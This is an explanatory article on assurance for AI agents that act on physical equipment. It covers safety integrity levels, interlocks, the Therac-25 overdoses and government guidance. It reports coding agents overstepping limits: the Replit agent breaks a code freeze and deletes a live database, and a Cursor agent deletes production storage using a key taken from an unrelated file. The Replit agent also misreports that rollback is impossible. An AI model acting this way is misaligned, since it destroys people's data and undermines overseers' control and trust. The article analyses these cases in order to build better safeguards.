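# Physical and safety-related actions by AI agents: deterministic controls, human oversight, and why the assurance differs from that for software writes

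## Physical actions, safety functions and software writes: the basic terms

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools, which are functions its designers let it call. If a trained model, such as a neural network or a large language model, chooses the actions, the program is a learned agent. Most learned agents work on files, databases and messages, but some now also send commands to industrial plants, vehicles, aircraft and laboratory equipment. Engineers in those fields have spent decades developing methods for deciding whether a machine is safe enough to run, and these methods require a kind of evidence that developers of office software rarely have to produce.

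A learned agent that looks after a pressure vessel at a chemical plant might have two tools, one that updates the vessel's maintenance record and one that opens the valve feeding gas into the vessel. The model outputs both calls as short pieces of structured text containing a tool name and a few values. Updating the record is a software write, an action that changes stored data, code or configuration and has no direct physical effect. Opening the valve is a physical action, a command that changes the state of equipment, material or energy in the world, directly or through a controller.

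An action counts as physical only if its physical effect is direct. A false entry that the vessel is empty could get a technician hurt, but somebody has to read it and act on it first, and can check the pressure gauge before doing so. Writing a new number to a live controller also changes stored data, but it counts as a physical action because a valve may move in response within a second. The receiving equipment is operational technology (OT), which the US standards agency NIST defines in its 2023 guide to OT security as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do.

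### Normal control and the safety function

A control loop usually sits between the agent's command and the gas. A sensor measures a quantity, here the pressure, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the value the operators want, and calculates a correction. An actuator (a valve, breaker, switch or motor) makes the correction, and the cycle repeats at intervals that, according to NIST, range from milliseconds to minutes. The controller is often a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that runs a stored program of logic, timing and arithmetic.

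All of this is normal control, and its purpose is to make the product. Within it, an agent can suggest a set point to an operator, write the set point itself, or replace the controller and drive the valve. Each step gives the agent more control over the gas, even if the model stays the same.

A safety function has the much narrower job of bringing equipment to a safe state, or keeping it in one, when a particular hazard arises. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the main standard in this field, gives an example in an overview of that standard, IEC (2022). To prevent a vessel from rupturing, a valve should open in 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar. If the agent's vessel has this protection, it is in a safe state when the relief valve is open and the pressure is falling. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such functions working correctly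 when needed. A thick steel wall also makes the vessel safer, but it isn't part of functional safety because it doesn't have to respond to anything.

Process plants commonly give these jobs to a safety instrumented system, whose sensors, logic and actuators are separate from those used for normal control. According to NIST, designers historically kept the two systems physically apart so that a fault in normal control could not disable the protection, though some modern products let them communicate. An interlock is simpler and blocks an action unless stated conditions hold. For example, it could prevent the feed valve from opening while the relief line is shut for repair.

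Actions that affect a safety function belong with physical actions, even when they take the form of software writes. For example, an agent with access to the safety system's settings could change 2.6 bar to 3.6 bar. Nothing would move, but the vessel would lose the protection its designers gave it, and people might not notice until the pressure rose.

### Why the two tools differ

If the agent wrongly overwrites the maintenance record, someone can restore yesterday's copy, although some software writes are irreversible, such as a deletion with no usable backup. Closing the feed valve again does not recover escaped gas or repair a burst vessel. The harm can also follow within seconds, whereas days may pass before anyone relies on a wrong record.

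Physical actions are also harder to rehearse than software writes. A software team can clone the database, run the agent on the clone, and expect the real database to behave in nearly the same way. No one can clone the vessel, and a simulator that models the gas probably leaves out the valve stem that sticks on cold mornings. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partner agencies from several countries, recommends starting on purpose-built test infrastructure, then moving to more realistic non-production systems with real hardware in the loop, before going to the live plant. Each stage resembles the plant more closely, but some differences remain until the agent runs on the plant itself.

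Physical actions and software writes also differ in how easily they can be stopped. An agent that edits records can stop halfway and leave a half-filled form. NIST describes rebooting as acceptable in information technology but often unacceptable in OT, where operators may have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Stopping can also be dangerous in itself. A reaction that gives off heat needs its cooling pump to keep running, and an aircraft can't pause in the air. Designers therefore have to find a safe state, which may not be "off", and a way of reaching it.

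NIST lists delayed business operations as the major risk for ordinary information systems, but its list for OT includes loss of life and damage to the environment. The people exposed to the vessel are the workers beside it and perhaps the neighbours, few of whom had any say in giving an agent control of the valve.

All five differences are matters of degree. Turning on a garden sprinkler is a physical action that is reversible and harmless, while an agent that wipes a hospital's drug records could kill patients. Sorting actions into the two classes is a first step, and a proper hazard analysis has to follow.

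### What makes a control deterministic

The usual solution to the valve problem is to let the learned agent propose actions and to put a more predictable system between the agent and the gas. Engineers call this deterministic control, a term that is easily misunderstood.

CISA notes that developers of large language models usually build in some randomness, so the same input does not always produce the same response. Developers can turn this randomness off. The network then gives the same output every time for the same input, apart from small numerical differences between machines, and is deterministic in the mathematical sense. This isn't enough, because repeatability only lets an engineer predict what the network will do on inputs that somebody has already tried.

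Suppose the agent reads eight sensors, each with a 12-bit reading that can take 4,096 values. The number of possible inputs is 2^96, or roughly 8 × 10^28. A computer that tried a million of them each second would need about 2.5 million billion years to try them all. The rule "open the relief valve whenever the pressure reading is 2.6 bar or more" can receive the same inputs, but an engineer can prove in one line of reasoning that the valve always stays shut below 2.6 bar and opens from 2.6 bar upward. The engineer can then test the rule at that boundary.

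A deterministic control is a fixed rule or mechanism outside the learned model. Its response to every input must be repeatable, and people must be able to specify and verify that response in advance. Many conventional programs are too large to analyse this way. A spring-loaded relief valve, which contains no software, meets both conditions. Runtime assurance applies the same idea to moving vehicles by having a verified monitor override an unverified controller near the edge of safe operation.

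Researchers are trying to make networks themselves more analysable. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a review of what railways would need before they could trust AI, describes certificates of robustness. For a network f and an input x, a certificate is a distance c such that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every disturbance δ smaller than c. This guarantee is useful against noisy sensors, but it covers only a small neighbourhood of one input, and it holds even if the output at x was wrong. For small networks, formal proofs can sometimes cover a stated property over a whole range of inputs, which makes the distinction between learned and analysable systems less sharp. A large language model that can operate a valve through a tool is still far from being analysable in this way.

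A deterministic rule can still be wrong. If someone types 26 bar instead of 2.6, the rule will fail to protect the vessel every time.

### Human approval and human supervision

Human oversight is the other common safeguard, and it takes two forms. Under human approval, a person must agree before an action runs. If the agent asks to open the feed valve, nothing happens until an operator confirms. Under human supervision, the agent opens the valve by itself while a person watches and can intervene. People use the phrase "human in the loop" for both, which obscures whether the agent needs approval before it acts.

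Approval fails when the person agrees without really checking, or lacks the information to check. Delay is usually harmless, because the valve stays where it is until the person approves the request. Under supervision, the action goes ahead unless the supervisor intervenes, so the supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm is done.

NIST calls human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations, but acknowledges on the same page that humans may be unable to meet a process's timing requirements reliably. The relief valve illustrates both points. It must open within 2 seconds, which is too short for an operator to read and approve a request dependably, and a supervisor would need to be watching the right gauge already. CISA similarly warns that where AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. A person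 can sensibly approve the plan to fill the vessel, but a mechanism must open the valve in time. A person is never a deterministic control, because nobody can specify in advance how a tired operator will respond to every display.

### Assurance and the safety integrity levels

Assurance means justified confidence. Watching the agent fill the vessel smoothly for a month gives an operator confidence, but it does not justify confidence in the relief function if the pressure never went near 2.6 bar.

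A safety case sets out this justification as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the vessel, the top claim might be that it will not rupture while holding this gas at this site. That claim rests on narrower ones (the relief valve is large enough, the sensor reads correctly, the agent cannot alter the threshold), each supported by a calculation, test record or inspection. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition of the general standard IEC 61508, describes the safety case as one way to demonstrate conformity and calls for arguments that are "clear, comprehensive and defensible". The latest published edition is from 2010, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for its successor.

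IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The level sets how rarely the function may fail dangerously and how rigorously its makers must build it. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when needed. A safe failure, such as a relief valve opening for no reason, may still cause disruption and expense.

The standard uses two scales, depending on how often a safety function is needed. A relief valve may go years without being needed, so its measure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when it is needed. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, puts the dividing line at one demand a year. For functions needed more often than that, or that run continuously, such as a train's speed control, the measure is dangerous failures per hour.

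| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Equivalent risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

On the demand scale, a SIL 2 function fails on fewer than one in a hundred of the occasions that call for it. The risk reduction is one divided by the PFD. IEC asks for a reduction of 150 in its vessel example, which works out at a PFD of about 0.0067, inside the SIL 2 band. (How much reduction a given hazard needs is a separate calculation.)

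On the hourly scale, SIL 4 means less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years of continuous running. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues put SIL 4 at one failure every 100,000 years, which fits only the strict end of the SIL 4 range. Both figures describe failure rates, not how long a machine will last. An operator with a thousand trains, each with one such function at the lenient end of the range, should expect a dangerous failure somewhere in the fleet about every eleven years.

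A SIL applies to a whole safety function, including the sensor, logic and valve, so neither a model nor a cable can have a SIL of its own. The draft third edition allows no failure target below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single safety-related system, on the ground that relatively complex systems can't at present do better.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare these figures with machine learning, where models typically aim for 80 to 99 per cent accuracy, and conclude that this falls far short. The comparison is rough because many of the wrong outputs that lower a model's accuracy do no harm, and the SIL covers only dangerous failures. Still, a model that is 99 per cent accurate and produces one output a second makes 36 errors an hour. For the model to get below the SIL 1 ceiling of 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, all but about one in 3.6 million of those errors would have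 to be harmless or caught by something else.

### Random and systematic failure

Measuring a model's error rate and looking up the corresponding safety level in the table is unreliable because of how models fail, even if the models improve.

Hardware wears out. A relay contact corrodes or a spring cracks at a moment nobody can predict, but across thousands of similar parts the failure rate is steady enough to measure. The ILO Encyclopaedia contrasts this random hardware failure with systematic faults, such as errors in specification or design that make a system fail under a particular combination of inputs or environmental condition. The mistyped 26 bar is a systematic fault, because it wasn't caused by ageing and will recur whenever the same conditions do.

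Software, including learned models, fails only systematically, because code does not wear out. If the training data held no images from a fogged camera, the model and every copy of it at other plants may misread the gauge each time the lens fogs. If the model's output is partly random, the error may appear in only three runs out of ten. The failure is still systematic, although it looks random, because no part has degraded and replacing the computer will not help.

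Duplication is the standard remedy for random failure, because a second pressure sensor will probably still work when the first one breaks. Adding a second copy of the same network does little, because it makes the same mistakes as the first. A failure rate measured at one site is also an unreliable guide to the rate at another, because it depends on how often the triggering conditions occur, so a model that errs once a year at a dry site may err weekly at a foggy one.

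The draft third edition of IEC 61508 states that the probability of systematic failure cannot in general be quantified, but it allows makers to claim the target figure if they have met all the standard's requirements for specifying, building, checking and changing the system. Operations Engineer's *Safety all the way through* explains that, in practice, nobody quantifies the performance of code, and assessors instead audit how people produced it. The SIL figure for a programmed function therefore rests partly on measurements of hardware and partly on a judgement, based on industrial experience, that disciplined work leaves few serious errors.

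Some evidence suggests that the discipline focuses on the right causes of failure. IEC cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause lay in the specification in 44 per cent of them, in design and implementation in 15 per cent, and in installation and commissioning in 6 per cent, so nearly two thirds of the failures were present before the equipment entered service. Changes after commissioning caused another 20 per cent. The sample is small and covers conventional control systems, so the percentages won't carry over to learned agents. The two largest categories, specification and later changes, are still a concern for these agents. A learned agent seldom has a full specification of what it should do on each input, because its developers use training examples instead, and they may replace the model several times a year.

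The usual software checks are also less informative for neural networks. One such check is code coverage, the share of a program's lines that tests have run. In a typical neural network, practically every input runs the same lines of arithmetic, so a single test can give full coverage and reveal almost nothing. According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies makes this point about coverage and recommends safeguards in the surrounding architecture, along with monitoring while the system runs.

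For the vessel, that means claiming SIL 2 for the relief function and no SIL for the agent. The claim holds only if the relief valve opens at 2.6 bar whatever the agent has commanded. So the relief function needs its own pressure sensor and valve, and the agent must not be able to change the threshold.

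## Two failures compared: a deleted database and the Therac-25 radiation machine

Two real systems lacked independent protection like the vessel's relief valve. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database, and the owner had the data back about a day later. Between 1985 and 1987 a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died as a result.

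### The Replit deletion

Replit is an online service whose agent builds software from plain-language instructions. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. Software teams normally keep the production database, which holds live data, separate from the development database, which they use for experiments. Replit used one database for both, and SaaStr admits in its account of the incident that nobody there had realised this.

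Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody could change the live system. Fortune (2025) reports that he had also told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent ran some queries that returned nothing, then ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. SaaStr mentions eleven warnings in capital letters against changing the code. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes the same number, but just after describing a different lapse, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. It is therefore unclear which instruction Lemkin repeated eleven times.

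The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and nothing outside the model could block a command. Lemkin complained that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted about the problem.

Lemkin then asked about a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state. The agent replied that this was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses, but according to SaaStr the agent had no access to the company's documentation. The agent also produced an apology in which it said it had panicked, and several news reports treated this as a confession. Server logs would be better evidence of what happened, because a language model generates an apology in the same way as any other answer, and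 this one came from the system that had just been wrong about the rollback.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development and production databases automatically, improve rollback and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads production data through a read-only copy. These deterministic controls hold even if the model misreads its instructions.

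### Deletions that took the backups too

Lemkin recovered his data by rollback because the deletion had left the saved versions intact. In February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wiped the systems behind Alexey Grigorev's course platform, DataTalks.Club. By contrast with Lemkin's case, all the automated snapshots disappeared along with two and a half years of coursework, Grigorev reports in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, where he blames his own over-reliance on the agent. He had approved the step. According to BestHub's retelling, he asked the agent to remove some duplicate resources, and it proposed a command that also removed the production systems. Amazon, his cloud provider, found a snapshot that customers cannot see and restored the data in about 24 hours.

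The deletion at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, happened without any approval. Its founder, Crane, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026). On 24 April an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for rehearsing changes. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access key it took from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses and did not know that its hosting company, Railway, let the same key delete production storage. In nine seconds, a single call removed the live database and its backups, which Railway kept on the same volume. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old.

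The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway eventually recovered the data from its own disaster snapshot.

In both 2026 cases, the customer was lucky that the provider held a copy the customer could not see. In a thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the operator of a children's education business was less lucky. The operator had lost data through a command inside the database and asked for the same recovery, but a reply explained that the PocketOS snapshot protected against the deletion of a whole volume, which is a very different event. A backup therefore has to be out of reach of anything that might destroy the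 original. It also has to be recent, and someone should have tested restoring it.

### How the Therac-25 overdosed patients

The Therac-25 involved no AI. A single programmer wrote its software in assembly language over several years for its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). The standard account, Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), draws on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files because no official inquiry took place.

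The Therac-25 treated tumours in two modes. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam with about 100 times the current struck a target to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter evened out. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. Its third position held a mirror for aiming with ordinary light, and the beam was supposed to stay off there. In *Medical Devices*, Leveson calls a wrong turntable position the basic hazard of machines with two modes, because the strong beam can then reach the patient without passing through the filter.

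The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits to prevent this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software for much of the protection.

On 21 March 1986, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within eight seconds. The overdose followed from these steps:

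1. The program had read the "x" and begun setting the machine's bending magnets for X-rays, which takes about eight seconds.
2. It was meant to watch for edits during that time, but a programming error made it stop watching after the first of several short delays, so it missed the correction.
3. A separate part of the program did read the "e" and moved the turntable to the electron position.
4. No part of the program compared the two settings. The screen showed "beam ready", and the operator turned the beam on.

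Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, when the prescription was 180 rads. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Three weeks later, a second patient at the same clinic was overdosed in the same way.

The January 1987 overdose in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. While the machine was being set up, a routine ran several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter occupied one byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command at exactly that moment, so the program skipped the check and the beam came on with the mirror in its path. If the timing of the command was random, the chance of this was about 0.4 per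 cent each time, low enough for the fault to go undetected through years of testing and use.

Both Tyler patients died from their overdoses. The Yakima patient, who already had terminal cancer, died from complications related to his overdose. A woman treated in Hamilton, Ontario, died of her cancer, but the autopsy showed that she would have lost a hip to the radiation had she lived.

### Why operators pressed "proceed"

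After the first Tyler overdose, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", a code that the clinic's manuals did not explain. It also displayed a dose of only 6 units out of 202. The strong beam had overwhelmed the measuring chambers, so the machine registered a massive overdose as an underdose. It treated the event as a "pause", which let the operator resume by pressing the P key. She pressed it, and the beam struck the patient again as he was getting up to find help. Neither the video link nor the intercom was working that day.

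The Tyler operator had good reason to think the message was harmless. Leveson reports that staff could press P up to five times before the machine required a full reset, and that a therapist at another clinic counted an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator testified that her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. She was paying attention, but the machine gave her a false reading, and she had learned from experience to ignore the only sign of trouble.

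### The same fault on the Therac-20

The strongest evidence about the missing interlocks came from the University of Chicago. Frank Borger, a physicist there, had noticed that a teaching Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week whenever new students were using it. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, Texas, which killed two people, he experimented with the students' odd ways of editing prescriptions and traced the problem to the same software error. On the Therac-20 the error was only a nuisance, because independent circuits kept the beam from turning on.

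The comparison shows that the consequences of a software fault depend on the equipment around it, though it isn't a controlled experiment because the machines differed in other ways. Interlocks can also hide faults. The Therac-20's circuits contained the error so well that nobody looked for it, and AECL had reused some of that machine's routines in the Therac-25. An operator who puts a learned agent behind an interlock should therefore investigate every trip, because each one may be the only warning of a fault that would do harm elsewhere.

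The Therac-25 matters for learned agents because its software was in most respects easier to assure than theirs. Engineers could read the code and, once they knew the cause, point to the faulty lines, which they can't do with a neural network. Yet Leveson and Turner found no sign of a proper test plan for the Therac-25, and the 2,700 hours of testing that AECL cited turned out to be hours of use. They also warn against blaming the accidents on software alone, since poor incident reporting and misplaced confidence contributed, and those failings can occur with any technology.

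### Detection, harm and recovery

The deletions were easy to detect. An empty database is obvious to anyone who opens it, and Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. With the Therac-25, ten months and five overdoses passed before the Tyler physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator found the first software fault. The operator practised her keystrokes until they could reproduce the error. AECL had meanwhile blamed the Hamilton overdose on a faulty switch, though it could not reproduce the failure, and told hospitals that its repair had improved safety by a factor of at least 100,000. The Yakima physicist later wrote that this figure was one reason the staff had not suspected the machine when a patient was burned there in December 1985.

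Physical harm is sometimes easier to notice than false data, though. A burst vessel is obvious, while the 4,000 fictional people in Lemkin's database could have misled its users for months.

The cases differ more clearly in how soon the harm followed. Both the nine-second deletion and the subsecond dose were too fast for a person to interrupt. The patient in Tyler was injured while the beam was still on, but PocketOS had until Saturday morning before its customers needed the missing records, and a better backup would have let it restore them overnight.

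Recovery differs just as much. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all got their data back, although PocketOS's customers still lost a working day and perhaps some trade. The December 1985 patient in Yakima needed surgery and skin grafts and kept a minor disability. She was among the luckier ones. (Owners who recover their data may also be readier to publish what happened, so three rescues out of three say little about the usual odds.)

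### What an independent protection would have changed

Separate databases would probably have prevented the Replit deletion, and off-site backups would have reduced the PocketOS loss to a few hours' work. Railway has since closed one gap by giving customers 48 hours to cancel a volume deletion made through its programming interface. Those deletions used to take effect at once, although deletions made through its website had always had the 48-hour delay.

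In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent sensor for the position of the Therac-25's turntable. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for one that November, but AECL did not fit it. Such a sensor, wired to block the beam, would have prevented the 1987 Yakima overdose, when the mirror was in the beam's path. It might not have helped in Tyler, where the turntable was in the position the operator wanted but the beam settings were wrong. Protection against that failure had to measure the beam itself. The original software shut-off needed three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds and let a massive dose through. AECL's eventual corrections included a hardware circuit that stops the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software is doing.

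Those corrections also meant that the regulator no longer had to rely on the software being free of faults. Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration wrote in 1987 that the agency could not be certain anyone had found every dangerous software fault, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results despite any that remained.

The PocketOS backups and the Therac-25's software checks failed for a similar reason. Each shared so much with the thing it was protecting that one event could defeat both. A sound backup can restore data after a deletion, but a dose of radiation can't be undone, so protection against it has to act beforehand, as an interlock does.

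### Borderline actions

A backup cannot undo some software writes either. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, restoring the database does not delete the stranger's copy. A payment may be recoverable only if the recipient or a bank cooperates. These writes need controls that apply before they happen, such as a spending limit or a person's approval.

Other software writes cause physical effects indirectly. Suppose an agent enters a drug dose in a patient's record. At one hospital a nurse checks the entry against the doctor's prescription before giving the drug, and at another an infusion pump loads the number automatically. The agent makes the same call to the same database in both places, but at the second hospital it is in effect operating the pump. A set point saved in a file that a controller reads at midnight also takes effect automatically, though someone could catch a mistake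 in the hours before then. New controller logic may do nothing for years until a rare condition triggers it, much as the Yakima fault had no effect until the 256th pass.

These examples suggest classifying an action by its foreseeable effect rather than its interface. This means tracing the written value to the first independent check that could catch an error. If equipment, material or energy changes before the value reaches such a check, the write is a physical action. A person reading the value counts as a check only if they have something to compare it with, which the Tyler operator did not.

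Railway's old arrangement shows the reason for this rule. A deletion could be reversed if made through the website but was permanent if made through the programming interface, which the agent happened to use. The Tyler overdose likewise began with a change to one letter on a form, which looks like data entry if only the typing is considered.

There are serious objections to relying on foreseeability. People differ in what they can foresee, and neither Crane nor AECL foresaw what happened. Almost every record, including a car rental booking, also affects the physical world eventually. If designers class too many writes as physical, operators will face a stream of approval requests and learn to click through them, as Therac-25 staff did with the P key. The most awkward objection is that a rule based on foreseeability needs judgement at the moment of action, so it is not a deterministic control.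 A simple program can verify which interface an agent is calling, but it can't verify what is foreseeable.

Designers can answer that last objection by making the judgement earlier, when they connect a tool to an agent. They can work out the worst foreseeable effect of anything the tool or its access key permits, and assign a fixed class accordingly. A simple program can then enforce the class on every call. PocketOS's key would have counted as able to destroy production data, whatever its intended purpose, provided someone had checked what it could do. Crane complains that Railway gave no warning, so part of the duty falls on whoever issues the key.

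Under this approach, an agent with an unrestricted command line and access to stored keys belongs in the strictest class that any of those keys would justify, because it can reach almost anything. Designers can avoid this by giving it several narrow tools instead. They also have to repeat the classification whenever a downstream system changes. Once the first hospital connects its infusion pumps to the patient records, for example, the agent's database tool can be used to give drugs, even though nobody has changed the agent.

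## Government guidance for AI agents in offices and in industrial plants

Government agencies divide their guidance on AI agents by workplace, which roughly matches the division between software writes and physical actions. CISA's guidance of December 2025 covers AI in operational technology. For offices, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026.

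Nine agencies from seven countries wrote the plant guidance: CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI from the United States, and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. All of them except the FBI and the German and Dutch agencies also wrote the office guidance.

CISA's guidance is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and covers machine learning, language models and agents. The guidance from ASD's ACSC focuses on agents built on language models in IT environments. Neither is binding. CISA describes all action under its guidance as voluntary, and ASD's ACSC describes its text as general material and accepts no liability for it. Any obligation therefore has to come from formal standards or binding law.

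The guidance from ASD's ACSC and from CISA offers little specific help with a language-model agent that writes set points in a plant. The ACSC guidance discusses agents at length but refers readers to CISA's plant guidance for governance in operational technology (OT). CISA's guidance includes agents in its scope, but both of its worked examples concern software that predicts when equipment will need maintenance.

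### Safety and the levels of a plant

In the plant guidance, "safety" on its own always means functional safety. CISA defines security separately, as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. AI developers often use "safety" to mean something else, such as a model's refusal to help with a crime. Passing tests of that kind provides no evidence about physical equipment such as a relief valve.

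CISA then places AI uses on the Purdue model, which is commonly used to describe a plant's computers in layers, from the equipment up to the head office. The last column of the table below adds the pressure vessel.

| Level | What it contains | AI uses that CISA describes | Pressure-vessel example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations | Pressure sensor, feed valve |
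| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state | Controller that moves the feed valve |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Predictive models that warn of equipment faults | Operator's screen |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs, advising operators | Archive of pressure readings |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows, analysis of plant data | Maintenance and purchasing records |

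Predictive models, which estimate quantities such as the time until a bearing fails, typically belong at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically belong at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The table describes common practice and does not prohibit an operator from connecting a language model to level 2. The entry for level 1 is surprising because a learned model that maintains a safe state comes close to performing a safety function. However, such a model may be small enough for engineers to prove some of its properties.

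### "Almost certainly should not"

CISA's strongest statement in the plant guidance, made in a table of risks, is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The reasons it gives are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that a model could mislead an operator by hallucinating, or producing a plausible but false answer.

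The statement can't apply to everything CISA calls AI, because CISA's definition is broad enough to include conventional control logic and some safety instrumented systems. It must apply only to learned systems, or to some of them, and the guidance doesn't make clear whether it covers a small predictive model at level 1.

"Safety decisions" is also undefined. Opening the relief valve at 2.6 bar is clearly one, and so is changing that threshold. Raising the feed rate looks like an ordinary production decision, but it can raise the pressure until the relief valve has to open. A narrow reading of the term would let the agent set the feed rate as long as something else protects the vessel. This is probably the most sensible interpretation, and it is consistent with functional safety principles.

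### Human control, exported data and fallback

For ordinary control, CISA advises operators to limit, though not forbid, active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. Under its guidance, if the AI only makes recommendations, operators can put them through the plant's existing process for reviewing changes. If the AI updates the control logic itself, operators should add points at which a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change of state brings in a person. NSA (2025), in its summary of the guidance, asks for a human in the loop only for critical decisions. Neither agency specifies whether the person must approve an action or only supervise it.

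An intervention point is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose the agent loses control of the feed valve at 2.2 bar and an alarm calls the operator. The operator has four minutes before the pressure reaches 2.6 bar if it is rising by 0.1 bar a minute, but only four seconds if a runaway reaction is raising it by 0.1 bar a second. In the second case, the relief valve has to release the pressure.

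A more dependable measure is to send data out of the plant without giving the AI standing access back in. The plant pushes readings to a separate network, where the model analyses a copy. CISA recommends one-way transfer for this. The strictest form is a data diode, a link with a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other, so no command can travel back through it, whatever the model outputs. The agent's advice then reaches a valve only if a person enters it. If the owner wants the agent to write set points directly, they have to open an inbound path, which removes this protection.

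CISA also wants any process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, with thresholds that determine when to switch. For the vessel, the ordinary controller could hold the last set point that an operator approved. Manual operation is harder to maintain as a fallback, because operators who rely on AI may lose the skills it requires. CISA suggests training them to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses.

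Finally, adding AI creates new ways for the plant to fail, and CISA tells operators to add these failure states to their safety and incident procedures. The agent might stop responding, keep sending commands based on hour-old readings, or reason correctly from a pressure in the wrong unit. For each case, engineers have to decide who will notice the failure, what the controller does in the meantime, and how to run the vessel without the agent.

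### The advice for offices

ASD's ACSC starts with a tighter restriction than CISA does, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also advises them to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or abolishing the task may carry less risk. This caution is partly due to the difficulty of testing agents, which may change their behaviour during an evaluation. The agencies consider current evaluation methods so limited that reliable validation of an agent's security is "nearly impossible".

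Under the guidance, designers or operators, not the agent, sort actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, then decide which need human approval. Moderate-stakes actions need the agreement of several agents. High-stakes actions, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, also need a person's approval. Under graduated autonomy, an agent starts with little access and gains more as evaluations go well, or loses some after failures. Operators should also keep earlier versions of the agent so that they can roll back to one known to behave well.

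Systems meant only for low-risk tasks still need controls for high-stakes actions, because routine work can lead to such actions. The PocketOS deletion, for example, began as routine work on a test copy. ASD's ACSC asks designers to prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to anything riskier by itself.

### Controls that weaken when the action is physical

Of the controls used for office agents, rollback loses the most value in an industrial plant. Restoring an earlier version of the agent may stop it from repeating a mistake, but operators may be unable to undo what it has already done to the plant.

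Graduated autonomy still helps, since an agent that can only suggest set points cannot open a valve. But it is hard to decide when to give the agent more autonomy, because good suggestions in normal operation are weak evidence of how it would perform in an emergency. Graduated autonomy also relies on learning from failures, which is reasonable when a failure means a misfiled invoice. In a plant, independent protection has to be in place before the agent receives any control, so that its early mistakes are survivable.

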